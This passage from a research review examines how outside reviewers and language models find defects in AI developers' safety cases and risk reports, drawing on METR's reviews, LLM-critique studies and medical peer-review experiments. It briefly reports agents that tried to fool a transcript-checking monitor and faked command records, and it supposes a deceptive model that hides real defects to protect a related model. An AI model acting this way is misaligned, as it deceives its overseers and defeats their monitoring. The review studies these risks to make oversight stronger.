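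This is weak evidence that experienced people reading alone find most of what matters and that the weeks of structured work add little. The readers had studied the review method the week before, so even their first reading wasn't really ad hoc. There was no second team that skipped the training or the structured analysis. The appendix has no count of how many doubts each person had or what share of the final list they covered, and the same people who wrote the doubts decided which ones matched the later findings.

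The structured work also produced a concrete example of people under ordinary oversight causing severe harm, the CrowdStrike outage. A reader might suspect on the first day that such harm is possible, but DeepMind would find that suspicion much easier to dismiss than an actual case.

When the team returned to its first lists of doubts at the end, it found a few significant points that nobody had developed. One was that the case covered whether the model could scheme but not whether it would be inclined to. Another was that DeepMind treated the ability as all or nothing, when a model might have it partially. A third was that DeepMind called its argument an inability argument, although part of it relied on human oversight. The team published only a combined summary of the six readers' first lists, so outsiders can't use them for a capture-recapture estimate.

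Barrett and colleagues think that with closer contact with DeepMind, they could have quickly rejected the case on grounds they found very early and asked for the missing information. Instead, they spent much of their time reconstructing things DeepMind may already have had, such as a description of the system.

### Access, time and the right to publish

| Review | What the reviewers had | Time | Developer's control over publication |
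|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal review, written answers, one staff interview | About ten weeks | Check for confidential information |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Unredacted report, internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | About three weeks | Redactions and a general veto |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Survey questions, internal review, some internal monitoring results | About seven weeks | Redactions and a general veto |
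| DeepMind, April 2026 | The published paper and a clarification of the main claim | Three months, part-time | None reported, though DeepMind could comment on a draft |

Anthropic never used its veto. The veto's only recorded effect on the text was in March, when METR reworded one minor objection to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic let METR disclose throughout that a review was under way, so people would at least have noticed if it was never published. But a reviewer who knows that the developer can block publication may soften a criticism without being asked. METR denies that this happened in October 2025, and wants future agreements to limit the developer's control to redactions.

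OpenAI has had similar control over outside reviews. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's method for testing whether someone could retrain its open model gpt-oss-120b to be dangerous, and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI set guidelines on which recommendations were in scope, and METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish. The following June, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

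A reviewer who sees the unredacted text can also reassure readers who can't. METR saw the five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version of its March report and judged that publishing them wouldn't have significantly improved the public's understanding of the risk. When no outside reviewer has seen the redacted passages, readers have to take the developer's word that they contain only trade secrets.

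METR has since done a broader assessment, covering AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. METR also says that the companies could approve which non-public evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control. Those terms are better than a general veto, but a company can still weaken a finding by keeping the evidence for it private.

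METR doesn't accept payment for this work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but AI companies give it access to models and free use of them, so it depends on their goodwill. Developers can also go without a review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company's public-benefit mission, may request an outside review of the company's risk reports, but thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August 2026 report.

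### What did the developers change?

Anthropic revised two of the three documents in response to METR and was expected to revise the third. An earlier version of the 2025 review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some of the issues in the published version are new, so Anthropic resolved more than the difference between the totals. In March 2026, its revisions removed 6 minor and 2 significant issues, leaving 9 minor and 6 significant ones. For the May review, METR expected Anthropic to disclose the missing survey answer and to add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements the survey had asked about.

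These last two changes make the report more accurate but barely strengthen the argument. Anthropic can correct a sentence in minutes, but the survey's lowest answer will still be "below 50%" unless Anthropic surveys people again. After the expected corrections, METR no longer objected to how Anthropic presented its evidence, but it still considered the evidence inadequate.

METR published two versions of each 2026 review, one for the original document and one for the revision, because revisions can remove the defects that prompted them. METR (2026) recommends the first version, since it covers the report as METR received it. Publishing both helps readers judge how good a developer's reports are before outsiders correct them.

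Barrett and colleagues report no changes to DeepMind's safety case. They reviewed a paper that was already public, and DeepMind had no obligation to reply.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that these organisations will get some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, including unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. This could be much more access than METR had when it reviewed Anthropic's reports.

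The details, many of which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes from the announcements, are more restrictive.

| Assessor | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI chooses which staff the assessors may talk to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than the broad survey that METR proposed |
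| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Six Apollo researchers will work at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's first assessment will last six weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulties, security risks or intellectual property, but not because the information is unfavourable.

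Apollo's publication terms with OpenAI are in some ways better than METR's were with Anthropic. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information but can't block a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. A more worrying rule prevents Apollo from publishing what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Under this rule, an employee's remark that a colleague had never answered a survey question would probably stay private unless OpenAI confirmed it or Apollo found the survey records.

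Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told reporters that only two of the outside assessors seem to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to staff who aren't on the approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI also said that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

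Short visits can limit reviewers as much as restricted access can. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, reports that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

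None of the four new assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as thezvi points out. Unless a later agreement covers this, it may go unchecked until Illinois starts requiring auditors in 2028.

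## Can language models find these defects?

Language models can find real defects in safety cases, but they raise many objections that a person has to check and discard. In a trial on two industrial safety cases, the developers accepted about a quarter of the doubts a model generated. It is much less clear how many defects models miss. Researchers have mostly had models score a safety case against set criteria or generate doubts about it. Reviewers have also used them to search records too long for anyone to read.

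### Fixed rules

An older approach was to find fallacies with fixed rules. In *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues proposed translating each statement in a safety argument into predicate logic, a notation that lets a computer search for patterns. If an engineer argued that a system is safe because each of its two parts is safe, the software would recognise the pattern and look for a premise about how the parts interact. If it found none, it would report fallacious composition, the mistake that both of Greenwell's readers noticed in the European airspace study. The proposal covers six fallacies, including circular arguments and faulty analogies.

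Rules like these give the same answer every time, and anyone can inspect them. But software that finds a premise about interactions can't tell whether the premise is true. Someone also has to translate the prose before the software can check it, and much of the difficulty is in that translation. For example, the invented developer never writes that later updates of Model M will resemble the tested snapshot. A translator would have to notice this assumption before entering it, and would then have found D6 without the software. A language model can read the prose directly, though it may give a different answer each time.

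### Scoring a case against Kelly's criteria

*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) turned the four steps of Kelly's review process into prompts for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models reviewed four cases, including those for a pain-relief pump and an instant-messaging server. The cases were small, with at most 76 elements each. By comparison, the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages, according to the paper.

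Each prompt covered one of Kelly's steps and came in three versions. The plain version described the criterion, the second added step-by-step instructions, and the third also included a person's review of a different case as an example. The researchers ran every combination five times, which produced 960 reviews.

Two of the researchers rated a sample of the reviews and agreed on guidelines, and one of them then rated all 960. The researchers had no answer key, so they couldn't calculate a detection rate, and they didn't compare the models' objections with those of human reviewers. The table gives the average ratings for the prompts that included an example, calculated from the published figures. Ratings run from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). "Coherent" means free of hallucinations (false or nonsensical statements).

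| Model | Informative | Coherent | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.6 |

All four models produced specific, well-explained reviews, but the assessor found them only moderately useful. This is a reason to be careful with automated reviews, because a detailed list of issues and repairs looks competent whether or not the issues are real.

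The models did better with the instructions and example than with the plain prompts. GPT-4o's average for usefulness improved from 4.4 to 3.1. A procedure seems to help models, much as it helps people who would otherwise have no guidance. But some of the improvement may be in presentation, since the instructions told the models to describe each issue and suggest a repair.

Two of the cases had known structural errors, so the results give a rough idea of what the models miss. Several elements of the pump case had the same label as another element. The models usually found at least half of these duplicates but did not reliably find all of them, although a few lines of ordinary code would. They also overlooked some claims marked as unfinished in the diagram.

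One duplicate label led to both a correct objection and a false positive. Two claims were labelled G3, one about the pump delivering too much of the drug and the other about it delivering too little. DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported that the first had no evidence. Gemini reported that neither had any, although the second was well supported.

Models also raised objections about documents that the cases cited but the researchers hadn't supplied. A person with those documents would dismiss such objections immediately, but an outside reviewer with only the published report can't, so they might be good questions to send to the developer.

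The models also scored each case from 1 (no errors) to 5 (full of errors). They barely agreed on individual cases, although their average scores were all between 2.5 and 3.75. Yu and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. It ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. With only four cases, even sensible judges might get a low kappa if the cases were about equally good. Still, a reviewer should probably give little weight to a model's overall score and read its objections instead.

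All four models came out between May 2024 and May 2025, so current ones may do considerably better.

### Generating doubts

Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, used GPT-4 to generate defeaters, the specific doubts that reviewers otherwise have to think of themselves. They tested it on two industrial safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control (317 nodes) and one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from damage (506 nodes). GPT-4 generated 171 defeaters for nine fragments of these arguments, so most nodes had none. The developers of the two cases confirmed that 25% of the defeaters, or about 43, were reasonable doubts or actual errors.

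That is an encouraging result for a method that takes so little effort, particularly as the developers presumably knew their own cases well. It's hard to tell whether they were too strict or too generous, because people may resist criticism of their own work, but "reasonable doubt" is also a fairly low bar.

Reviewers separately rated how well each defeater explained what was wrong, where in the argument the problem was, and why it mattered. Each part got 0 if it was missing or unusable, 1 if generic, and 2 if specific and reasonable. For example, one defeater for the CERN case was that the argument relied entirely on one monitoring system to detect dangerous beam loss. It got 2 for both what and where, but 1 for why, because its claim that the monitoring system might fail was just an assumption.

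*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025), a slide presentation about the project, reports that about 52% of the defeaters were concrete in all three parts and only about 5% contained hallucinations that nobody could repair. Since developers confirmed only 25%, many of the concrete defeaters must not have been worth acting on.

The reviewers often disagreed about these ratings. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) calculated kappa for each part from two reviewers' ratings.

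| Part of the defeater | Cruise control | CERN |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Where it is | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Why it matters | −0.02 | 0.15 |

For the cruise control case, the two reviewers gave the same "why" rating to 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56%. Chance would have produced about 57% agreement, because both reviewers gave mostly 2s. The ratings measure how well each defeater was explained, so they don't show that the reviewers disagreed about which doubts were valid. But people who can't agree on whether a reason is specific will probably also disagree about whether it is a good one.

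In a separate study, eight practitioners used the tool while developing safety cases and added about 32% of the defeaters it suggested to their work. Viger reports that about 23% of the defeaters in this study came only from people and about 30% only from the model. The practitioners found the tool especially useful as a check after their own first pass. That order seems wise, because someone who starts with the model's list may stop looking at the end of it.

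Even this study does not show whether people with a model find more defects than people who read for the same time without one. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, a 2025 survey of this research, suggests that such comparisons are rare. It counts eight papers that tested whether their methods worked. The tests were of three broad kinds: asking models questions about notation, comparing their output with something a person had made, and comparing models or prompts with each other.

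### Can software filter the doubts?

If only a quarter of the defeaters are worth acting on, an automatic filter would save people a lot of time. Rohlinger and colleagues tried to automate the reviewers' ratings for "what" and "why". They used an older language model, BERT, to turn each defeater into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They trained classifiers mainly on defeaters the two reviewers had rated alike, and tested the classifiers on defeaters where the reviewers had disagreed.

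They report an average F1 score of 0.84. F1 combines false alarms and misses into one number, and 1 is perfect. But a rating appears to have counted as correct if it matched either reviewer's, so when one reviewer gave a 1 and the other a 2, both answers would be right. The same classifier's F1 scores against each reviewer separately ranged from 0.43 to 0.69.

The model's kappa with each reviewer was 0.34 for "what" in the cruise control case and close to zero for the rest. Rohlinger and colleagues point out that the model agreed with the reviewers better than they agreed with each other, since kappa between reviewers was as low as −0.50. However, they had selected these defeaters because the reviewers disagreed about them, which made agreement between reviewers an easy baseline to beat.

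The classifier also gave the top rating 169 times out of 184, which makes it nearly useless as a filter. Even a classifier that matched the reviewers perfectly would remove only vague defeaters. It would pass mistaken defeaters that are specific and well explained, and those probably take the longest to check.

### Searching records nobody has time to read

The three people who investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had little choice but to use language models, because there was too much material to read themselves. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI. They had to review about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions, plus more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Semafor compares the transcripts alone to about 10,000 novels.

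Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, used a classifier to sort the messages by purpose. It was "especially unreliable" at distinguishing attempts to trick an automated scorer from attempts to tamper with logs, so they merged the two categories in their chart.

This was a good solution because the merged category still supported their broader conclusion about what most of the messages were for. If the investigation had depended on whether the agents had tampered with logs, the investigators would have had to read those messages themselves. In general, reviewers can tolerate some errors in a count across thousands of messages, as long as the errors don't all skew the count in the same direction, but not in a finding that rests on one message.

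Reviewers can estimate the error rate by checking a random sample of labels. If a person checks 50 labels and finds 5 wrong, the error rate is probably between 4% and 21%. The check takes perhaps an hour, and readers can use the result to judge how much to trust the chart.

### What false positives cost

If a person needs *c* minutes to check each objection and a share *p* of the objections are valid, each valid objection takes *c*/*p* minutes to find. If the developers in Viger's study needed 10 minutes per defeater and 25% were valid, they would spend 40 minutes on each valid one. Practitioners using perspective-based reading on design diagrams needed a similar 56 minutes per defect, though the two kinds of defect aren't really comparable. If only 5% of the defeaters were valid, each valid one would take 200 minutes, and the developers might do better to reread the document themselves.

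Searching for something rare makes the problem much worse. Suppose 700 of 70,000 messages contain evidence of a serious problem, and a model flags 90% of those 700 and 5% of the rest. It will flag 630 messages correctly and 3,465 wrongly, so about 85% of its flags will be false positives, even though it classifies roughly 95% of all the messages correctly.

Checking an objection to an AI safety document can also take far more than 10 minutes. The developer would have to rerun the tests to settle D4, the missing tools. If METR had sent Anthropic 171 questions about its March report and three-quarters had been pointless, Anthropic might have stopped answering carefully.

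Viger argues that false positives are at least safe mistakes. Engineers review the tool's output as a set of questions, so a hallucinated defeater makes people too cautious rather than falsely confident. This is right for a single defeater, but a model can supply hundreds of easy doubts, and a safety case with 150 resolved defeaters would look thorough even if nobody had raised D5. Engineers who have dismissed 20 bad objections in a row may also dismiss the twenty-first without much thought.

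### When a model reviews its own relatives

An AI developer will often find it easiest to have its own model review its safety documents. If the same model helped write the document, it may miss the same gaps both times, much as students with the same training missed the same faults. The problem is harder when the document assesses whether the model would deceive people, because a deceptive model could also produce a clean review. A clean review from that model therefore provides almost no evidence.

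The Hugging Face investigation came close to this situation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the findings, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the rest to an unreleased OpenAI model. OpenAI gave the investigators unusually high usage limits to speed up their analysis of the data, which suggests that at least some of the analysis ran on OpenAI's models.

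The records may also be unreliable. The agents believed that a model would check their transcripts for cheating, and they researched ways to fool it. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained some faked records of commands, although all the faking they saw was small-scale.

Using another company's model would reduce the risk of shared blind spots, but a developer may not want a competitor's model to process its unredacted report. A related model can still point out defects that anyone can check, such as different scores in the text and the table. The reviewer doesn't have to trust the model to confirm a defect like this, but learns very little if the model reports no problems.

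A reviewer could learn somewhat more by planting a few defects in a copy of the document and counting how many the model reports. If the model misses most of them, its failure to report others is no evidence that the document has none. A good result would be some evidence of skill, but a model could report the planted defects and leave out the real ones to protect a related model.

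## Do the findings on software documents carry over?

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have run a controlled comparison of reading techniques on safety cases or AI evaluation reports. The finding most likely to carry over is that reading with some procedure is better than reading with none. It is much less certain that perspective-based reading would beat a checklist, because the software results were mixed and safety documents only partly meet the conditions behind them. The closest evidence comes from medical journals, where reviewers found on average a third or fewer of the major errors researchers had planted.

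### Little evidence on safety cases in general

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins conclude in *Safety Cases* that the evidence for the value of safety cases is weak. All three research safety cases at the University of York, so they had little reason to exaggerate the problem. They call published accounts of successful projects "little more than detailed anecdotes". NASA's 2017 review, the main earlier one, relied on existing literature and on interviews in which people described their own practice.

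Habli and colleagues also explain why experiments are rare. Companies publish few safety cases and often can't share their data, and there is little funding for such work. To learn whether safety cases prevent accidents, researchers would also have to follow real projects for years. Habli and colleagues outline a study that would compare three ways of justifying the safety of aircraft software: a structured safety case, a detailed log of hazards, and the documents that a certification standard requires. Researchers would then count the safety events that the software caused over five years. Managers are unlikely to pay for the same assurance work twice, so Habli and colleagues think case studies are more practical, although they would prefer experiments.

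Most of these obstacles don't apply to an experiment on reading. Researchers would need willing readers, two documents and a few hours of each reader's time, and they could score the results without waiting for an accident. AI developers also publish some of their risk reports and evaluation reports, so examples are easier to find. Until someone runs the experiment, the best approach is to check what the software results depend on.

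### A list of defects and a complete document

Every detection rate in the software experiments depends on a list of known defects. Planting defects in a safety document would provide such a list, so comparing how many planted defects each technique finds should be about as meaningful as it was for software.

Johnson and Tjahjono found that meetings reduce false positives. Results on false positives are less likely to carry over, because a safety argument has no definitive list of defects to check reviewers' reports against.

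Readers in the software experiments also had most of what they needed to find the defects. A requirements document is supposed to be complete enough for a programmer to work from, and the developers at Bosch could compare the code with its specification. AI developers' documents are much less complete, and METR found some of its important objections to Anthropic's reports only by asking questions.

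A reading technique can only help reviewers find defects that are visible in the text, which limits its benefit. Suppose 60% of a report's important defects are visible in the text, and a better technique raises a team's detection rate for those from 60% to 70%. The team then finds 42% of all the important defects instead of 36%, so an advantage of 10 percentage points in an experiment becomes 6 in practice.

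Some defects show up only when a reviewer compares versions of a document. Feakins and colleagues describe a safety case as a document that engineers maintain from the start of development until they retire the system, but the reader of a published AI report usually sees one edition, written around the time of release. METR noticed by comparing two successive reports that Anthropic had dropped a condition from its argument. An experiment that gives reviewers a single document can't measure whether they would catch such a change.

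Perspective-based reading might work better when documents are incomplete, because each gap in what the reader makes from the document raises a question for the developer. A good checklist can also lead to questions, and the software researchers scored only defects, so nobody knows which technique produces more useful questions.

### Roles and readers

Perspective-based reading depends on knowing who will use the document and what they will make from it. Executives, auditors and customers use risk reports mainly to make decisions, which doesn't force them to work through every part of the report the way writing tests from a software document does. This is why the roles in the earlier example, such as the statistician and the threat analyst, were based partly on expertise.

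Roles like these could work better than the software ones, because a statistician and a threat analyst would notice different things even without instructions. The students in Lund had similar knowledge and tended to find the same defects whichever role they took. But a report on biological or cyber risk covers more fields than three or four people know, so more defects could fall outside everyone's role, and a perspective team's advantage could be smaller than it was for software.

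Most software experiments compared people with similar training who read for a few hours at most. Reviewers of AI safety documents have more varied backgrounds and may spend weeks on one document. These differences matter most for the finding that a procedure is better than none, because at NASA and in Maryland the benefit was clearest for unfamiliar documents or less experienced readers. Experts in AI evaluation might gain little from one. However, hardly anyone has been reviewing AI risk reports for long, so even experts may be near-beginners at it. Extra time could also reduce the difference between techniques, since a reader with three months will probably return to things they missed the first time.

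How familiar the system is might also matter. Habli and colleagues hypothesize that a clearer and more rigorous argument would make very little difference for ordinary aircraft brake software but would reduce safety events for software that taxis an aircraft by itself. If they are right, a technique that researchers tested on a document about a cash machine could have quite a different effect on one about a new AI model.

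### Authors who want a favourable answer

The defects in the software experiments were ordinary mistakes or had been inserted by the experimenters, and nobody had tried to hide them. A programmer usually benefits when a colleague finds a bug before the customer does. An AI developer also benefits from discovering a dangerous flaw, but it has competitors and a release date that a reviewer's objection could delay.

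Checklists seem particularly easy to prepare for, because a developer who knows the questions can write a sentence to satisfy each one, including "we considered the limitations of this test". Feakins and colleagues explain that safety engineers call documents "paper safety" when they only confirm what their writers had already decided. It is harder to prepare for a threat analyst who tries to match each kind of help an attacker needs with a test result, although a developer who knows the reviewers' roles could prepare for those too.

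Authors with a stake in the answer don't always conceal problems. Anthropic told METR about failed scans and a flawed experiment that METR couldn't have discovered by itself. But detection rates and estimates of how many defects remain could be too optimistic if authors have made the most damaging defects the hardest to see. The software experiments can't measure this effect, because the people who wrote the documents weren't trying to persuade anyone.

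### Planted errors in medical papers

Reviewing a safety case or capability evaluation report is more like reviewing a medical paper than inspecting a software document. Medical journal reviewers assess a conclusion that the authors have drawn from evidence, usually without access to the raw data, and the authors want a favourable decision. In several experiments, researchers planted errors in papers and counted how many the reviewers reported.

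In 1998, Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight weaknesses to a paper that a general medical journal had already accepted. They sent it to 420 reviewers, and the 221 who returned reports mentioned an average of two weaknesses each. According to *The Peer Review Process*, nobody found more than five. The researchers had hidden the authors' names from some reviewers and asked some to sign their reports, but neither change affected how many weaknesses the reviewers found. Outside reviewers of AI documents often know whose work they are reading. This result suggests that hiding the developer's name would not help them find more.

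In a larger experiment at the BMJ, researchers inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three published papers about randomised trials, in which chance decides who receives which treatment. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*.

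A typical reviewer found about 30% of the major errors. Three such reviewers working independently would find about 66% between them if all the errors were equally easy to find, but some were much easier than others, so they would probably find fewer. The error reviewers found most often was a bias in how the researchers had assigned patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection noticed it. Reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors about the context of the study.

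These rates may underestimate what reviewers can do. The journal asked for a recommendation as well as comments, and Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, suggest that some reviewers stopped looking once they had found enough to justify rejecting the paper. Some also found the original published versions. A few of these reviewers assumed that the papers must be good, while others realised that someone had corrupted them and searched harder.

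Stopping early would also be a problem when reviewing safety documents. One fatal flaw in the invented report about Model M is enough to reject its conclusion, but if the reviewer stops there, the developer could fix that flaw and leave the other five defects in place. Researchers running experiments on safety documents, and anyone commissioning a real review, should therefore ask reviewers to find every defect.

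In a 1998 experiment by Baxt and colleagues, *Annals of Emergency Medicine* sent 203 reviewers a fictitious manuscript with major and minor errors (described on the medical blog KevinMD, 2013). Callaham, also using a fictitious manuscript, found that reviewers whom editors had rated highly reported twice as many flaws as poorly rated ones. As in the software studies, averages can hide large differences between reviewers.

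It is harder to identify good reviewers from their qualifications. KevinMD describes a study of 2,856 reviews by 308 people for the same journal, in which experience, academic rank and formal training in statistics or epidemiology did not significantly predict better reviews. Schroter and colleagues, however, cite earlier research which found that extended training in these subjects was associated with better reviewing. If past reviews are the better guide, organisations will struggle to choose reviewers for AI documents, because few candidates have past reviews to judge.

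### What a day of training achieved

The BMJ experiment also tested training. After the first paper, one group of reviewers attended a full-day workshop, another received a package to study at home, and a control group received neither. The workshop and the package both covered what editors want and how to appraise a randomised trial.

| Group | Major errors found in second paper | In third paper, about six months later |
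|---|---|---|
| Home study | 3.14 | 3.37 |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 |

On the second paper, trained reviewers found about one more of the nine errors than untrained reviewers did, an advantage of 9 to 11 percentage points. Schroter and colleagues call the improvement slight, but it is about as large as the advantage of perspectives over checklists at Bosch. On the third paper, the difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for earlier scores and for making several comparisons.

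The safest conclusion is that the benefit was small and may have faded, but there is no proof that it disappeared. The home-study group was still ahead by 0.66 errors, about two-thirds of its earlier lead, and the control group had improved. Some reviewers had dropped out by then, and those who left early had found fewer errors in the first paper.

*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis of four trials with 616 reviewers, found no effect of training on the quality of reviews, although the results varied considerably between trials. Quality ratings also cover whether comments are constructive, for example, so a reviewer could find more errors without getting a better rating. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, concludes that training may slightly improve error detection.

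These results don't contradict the software experiments, because training in general appraisal, unlike a reading technique, doesn't give the reviewer a task to carry out on each page. They do suggest that a short course for reviewers of AI safety documents would have only a small effect on its own. The home-study group did at least as well as the workshop group, which is mildly reassuring for anyone who plans to distribute written instructions.

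### Checklists for journal reviewers

Journals have tried checklists in several ways, with different results. In a 2011 trial by Cobo and colleagues, some papers got an additional review based on reporting guidelines, which list what authors should disclose. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes the result as a possible but inconclusive small improvement in the papers. Cochrane reviewed two studies, covering 421 manuscripts, in which editors emailed reviewers to remind them to check the items on a reporting checklist. The reminders probably had little or no effect on how complete the papers were.

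Those trials measured the papers, so a reviewer's comment counted only if the author acted on it. Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, measured detection instead. They recruited 119 people who had never reviewed a randomised trial, trained them online and gave each one a different manuscript. Each person used a tool that broke eight important reporting requirements into specific questions. The tool also included an instruction to compare the paper's main outcome with the one registered in advance, since switching to a more flattering outcome is a known form of misreporting.

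Pairs of experienced reviewers then decided which items were deficient. Chauvin and colleagues compared the novices' answers with the reviews the journals had received for the same manuscripts. In the table, a false alarm is an objection to an item that the experts considered adequate.

| Item | Deficiencies novices caught | Novices' false alarms | Deficiencies usual reviewers caught | Usual reviewers' false alarms |
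|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial registration | 89% | 5% | 11% | 12% |
| Method of random assignment | 76% | 15% | 34% | 23% |
| Number of patients at each stage | 92% | 79% | 18% | 21% |
| Harms to patients | 97% | 92% | 10% | 25% |
| Switched main outcome | 61% | 23% | 11% | 2% |
| All nine items | 84% | 37% | 19% | 20% |

The novices caught more than four times as many deficiencies overall. But the comparison is unfair to the usual reviewers, because nobody had asked them to check these items, and the researchers counted their silence as approval. The study also wasn't randomised. It is good evidence that people do a neglected task much more reliably when it is their only job, but much weaker evidence about whether checklists work better than another technique.

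Novices did much better on some items than on others. They were excellent at checking whether a paper included the trial's registration, which has a clear answer. For harms to patients, they objected to 97% of the deficient papers and 92% of the adequate ones, so their objections barely distinguished the two. Under the tool, an item was deficient if any detail was missing, while the experts objected only if the gap would be a real barrier to using the trial in a systematic review. Someone applying a detailed checklist to an AI evaluation report could easily make the same mistake and flag missing details that don't affect the conclusion.

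The switched outcomes resemble hidden defects, since a reader can discover them only by consulting a record outside the paper. The experts identified 36 switches. The usual reviewers caught 4 of them and the novices caught 22, but the novices also reported 19 false ones. If an AI developer registered its thresholds before testing a model, a reviewer with little expertise could compare them with the thresholds in the report, though someone more experienced should check any switch the reviewer reports.

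Chauvin and colleagues mainly measured how many of the nine items a reviewer classified correctly. The novices averaged 6.39 and the usual reviewers 5.03. Someone who never objected to anything would have scored about 5.5, because 650 of the 1,071 items were adequate. An experiment on safety documents should therefore report detection and false alarms separately, since a reviewer who raises no objections can get a higher combined score than one who finds real defects.

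### An experiment that could settle it

In a review of randomised experiments on peer review that he revised in January 2026, Boudreau still describes causal research on the subject as limited. Even a fairly small experiment on how reviewers assess AI safety documents would be a big improvement on the existing evidence.

The researchers could recruit 40 people who might review such documents, and write two realistic evaluation reports with 15 planted defects in each. Every reviewer would read one report with a checklist and the other from an assigned perspective, with the same time limit for both. Half would start with the checklist and half with the assigned perspective. Within each half, ten people would read one report first and ten would read the other first, so each technique would be used equally often on each report.

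The choice of defects could decide the result. In the trial described in *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, researchers planted ten errors in each of five papers by breaking reporting guidelines. That is sensible for teaching, but here it would favour any checklist based on the same guidelines. Someone who hasn't seen the checklist or the perspectives should plant the defects. Most of the defects should be weak steps in the reasoning, because METR's objections to real reports are mostly about those. The reports should be about invented models, so that nobody can look up the original.

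Scoring planted defects should be manageable. In the BMJ experiment, two people independently counted the major errors each review had caught, and their counts had an intraclass correlation of 0.91, where 1 means perfect agreement. The figure for overall review quality was only 0.65. A separate panel would have to judge objections that weren't on the list of planted defects, without knowing which technique had produced them. Its verdicts would be less reliable, so the researchers should publish them separately.

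Researchers should also keep everything the readers make, such as tables and lists. Habli and colleagues want researchers to test explanations of how a safety method works, as well as whether it works. If perspectives help because making something exposes gaps, readers are likely to report defects where their tables or lists have blanks. If those readers find more defects throughout the document, including parts their task didn't cover, they may just be reading more carefully.

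Each reader would have two scores, and the researchers would analyse the difference between them. If these differences have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the standard error of the average is

20 / √40 ≈ 3.2 points.

A study has 80% power to detect a difference if it would produce a statistically significant result 80% of the time when the difference is real. The smallest difference this study could detect with that power is about 2.8 standard errors, or 9 points, which is between one and two of the 15 defects. If the researchers measured an average difference of zero, the 95% range would extend about 6 points either way, so they could rule out a 10-point advantage for individual readers.

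The assumption of 20 points may be optimistic. In the BMJ experiment, reviewers' scores on the first paper had a standard deviation of 1.9 errors out of nine, or 21 points. If *r* is the correlation between a reader's two scores, the standard deviation of the differences is

21 × √(2(1 − *r*)).

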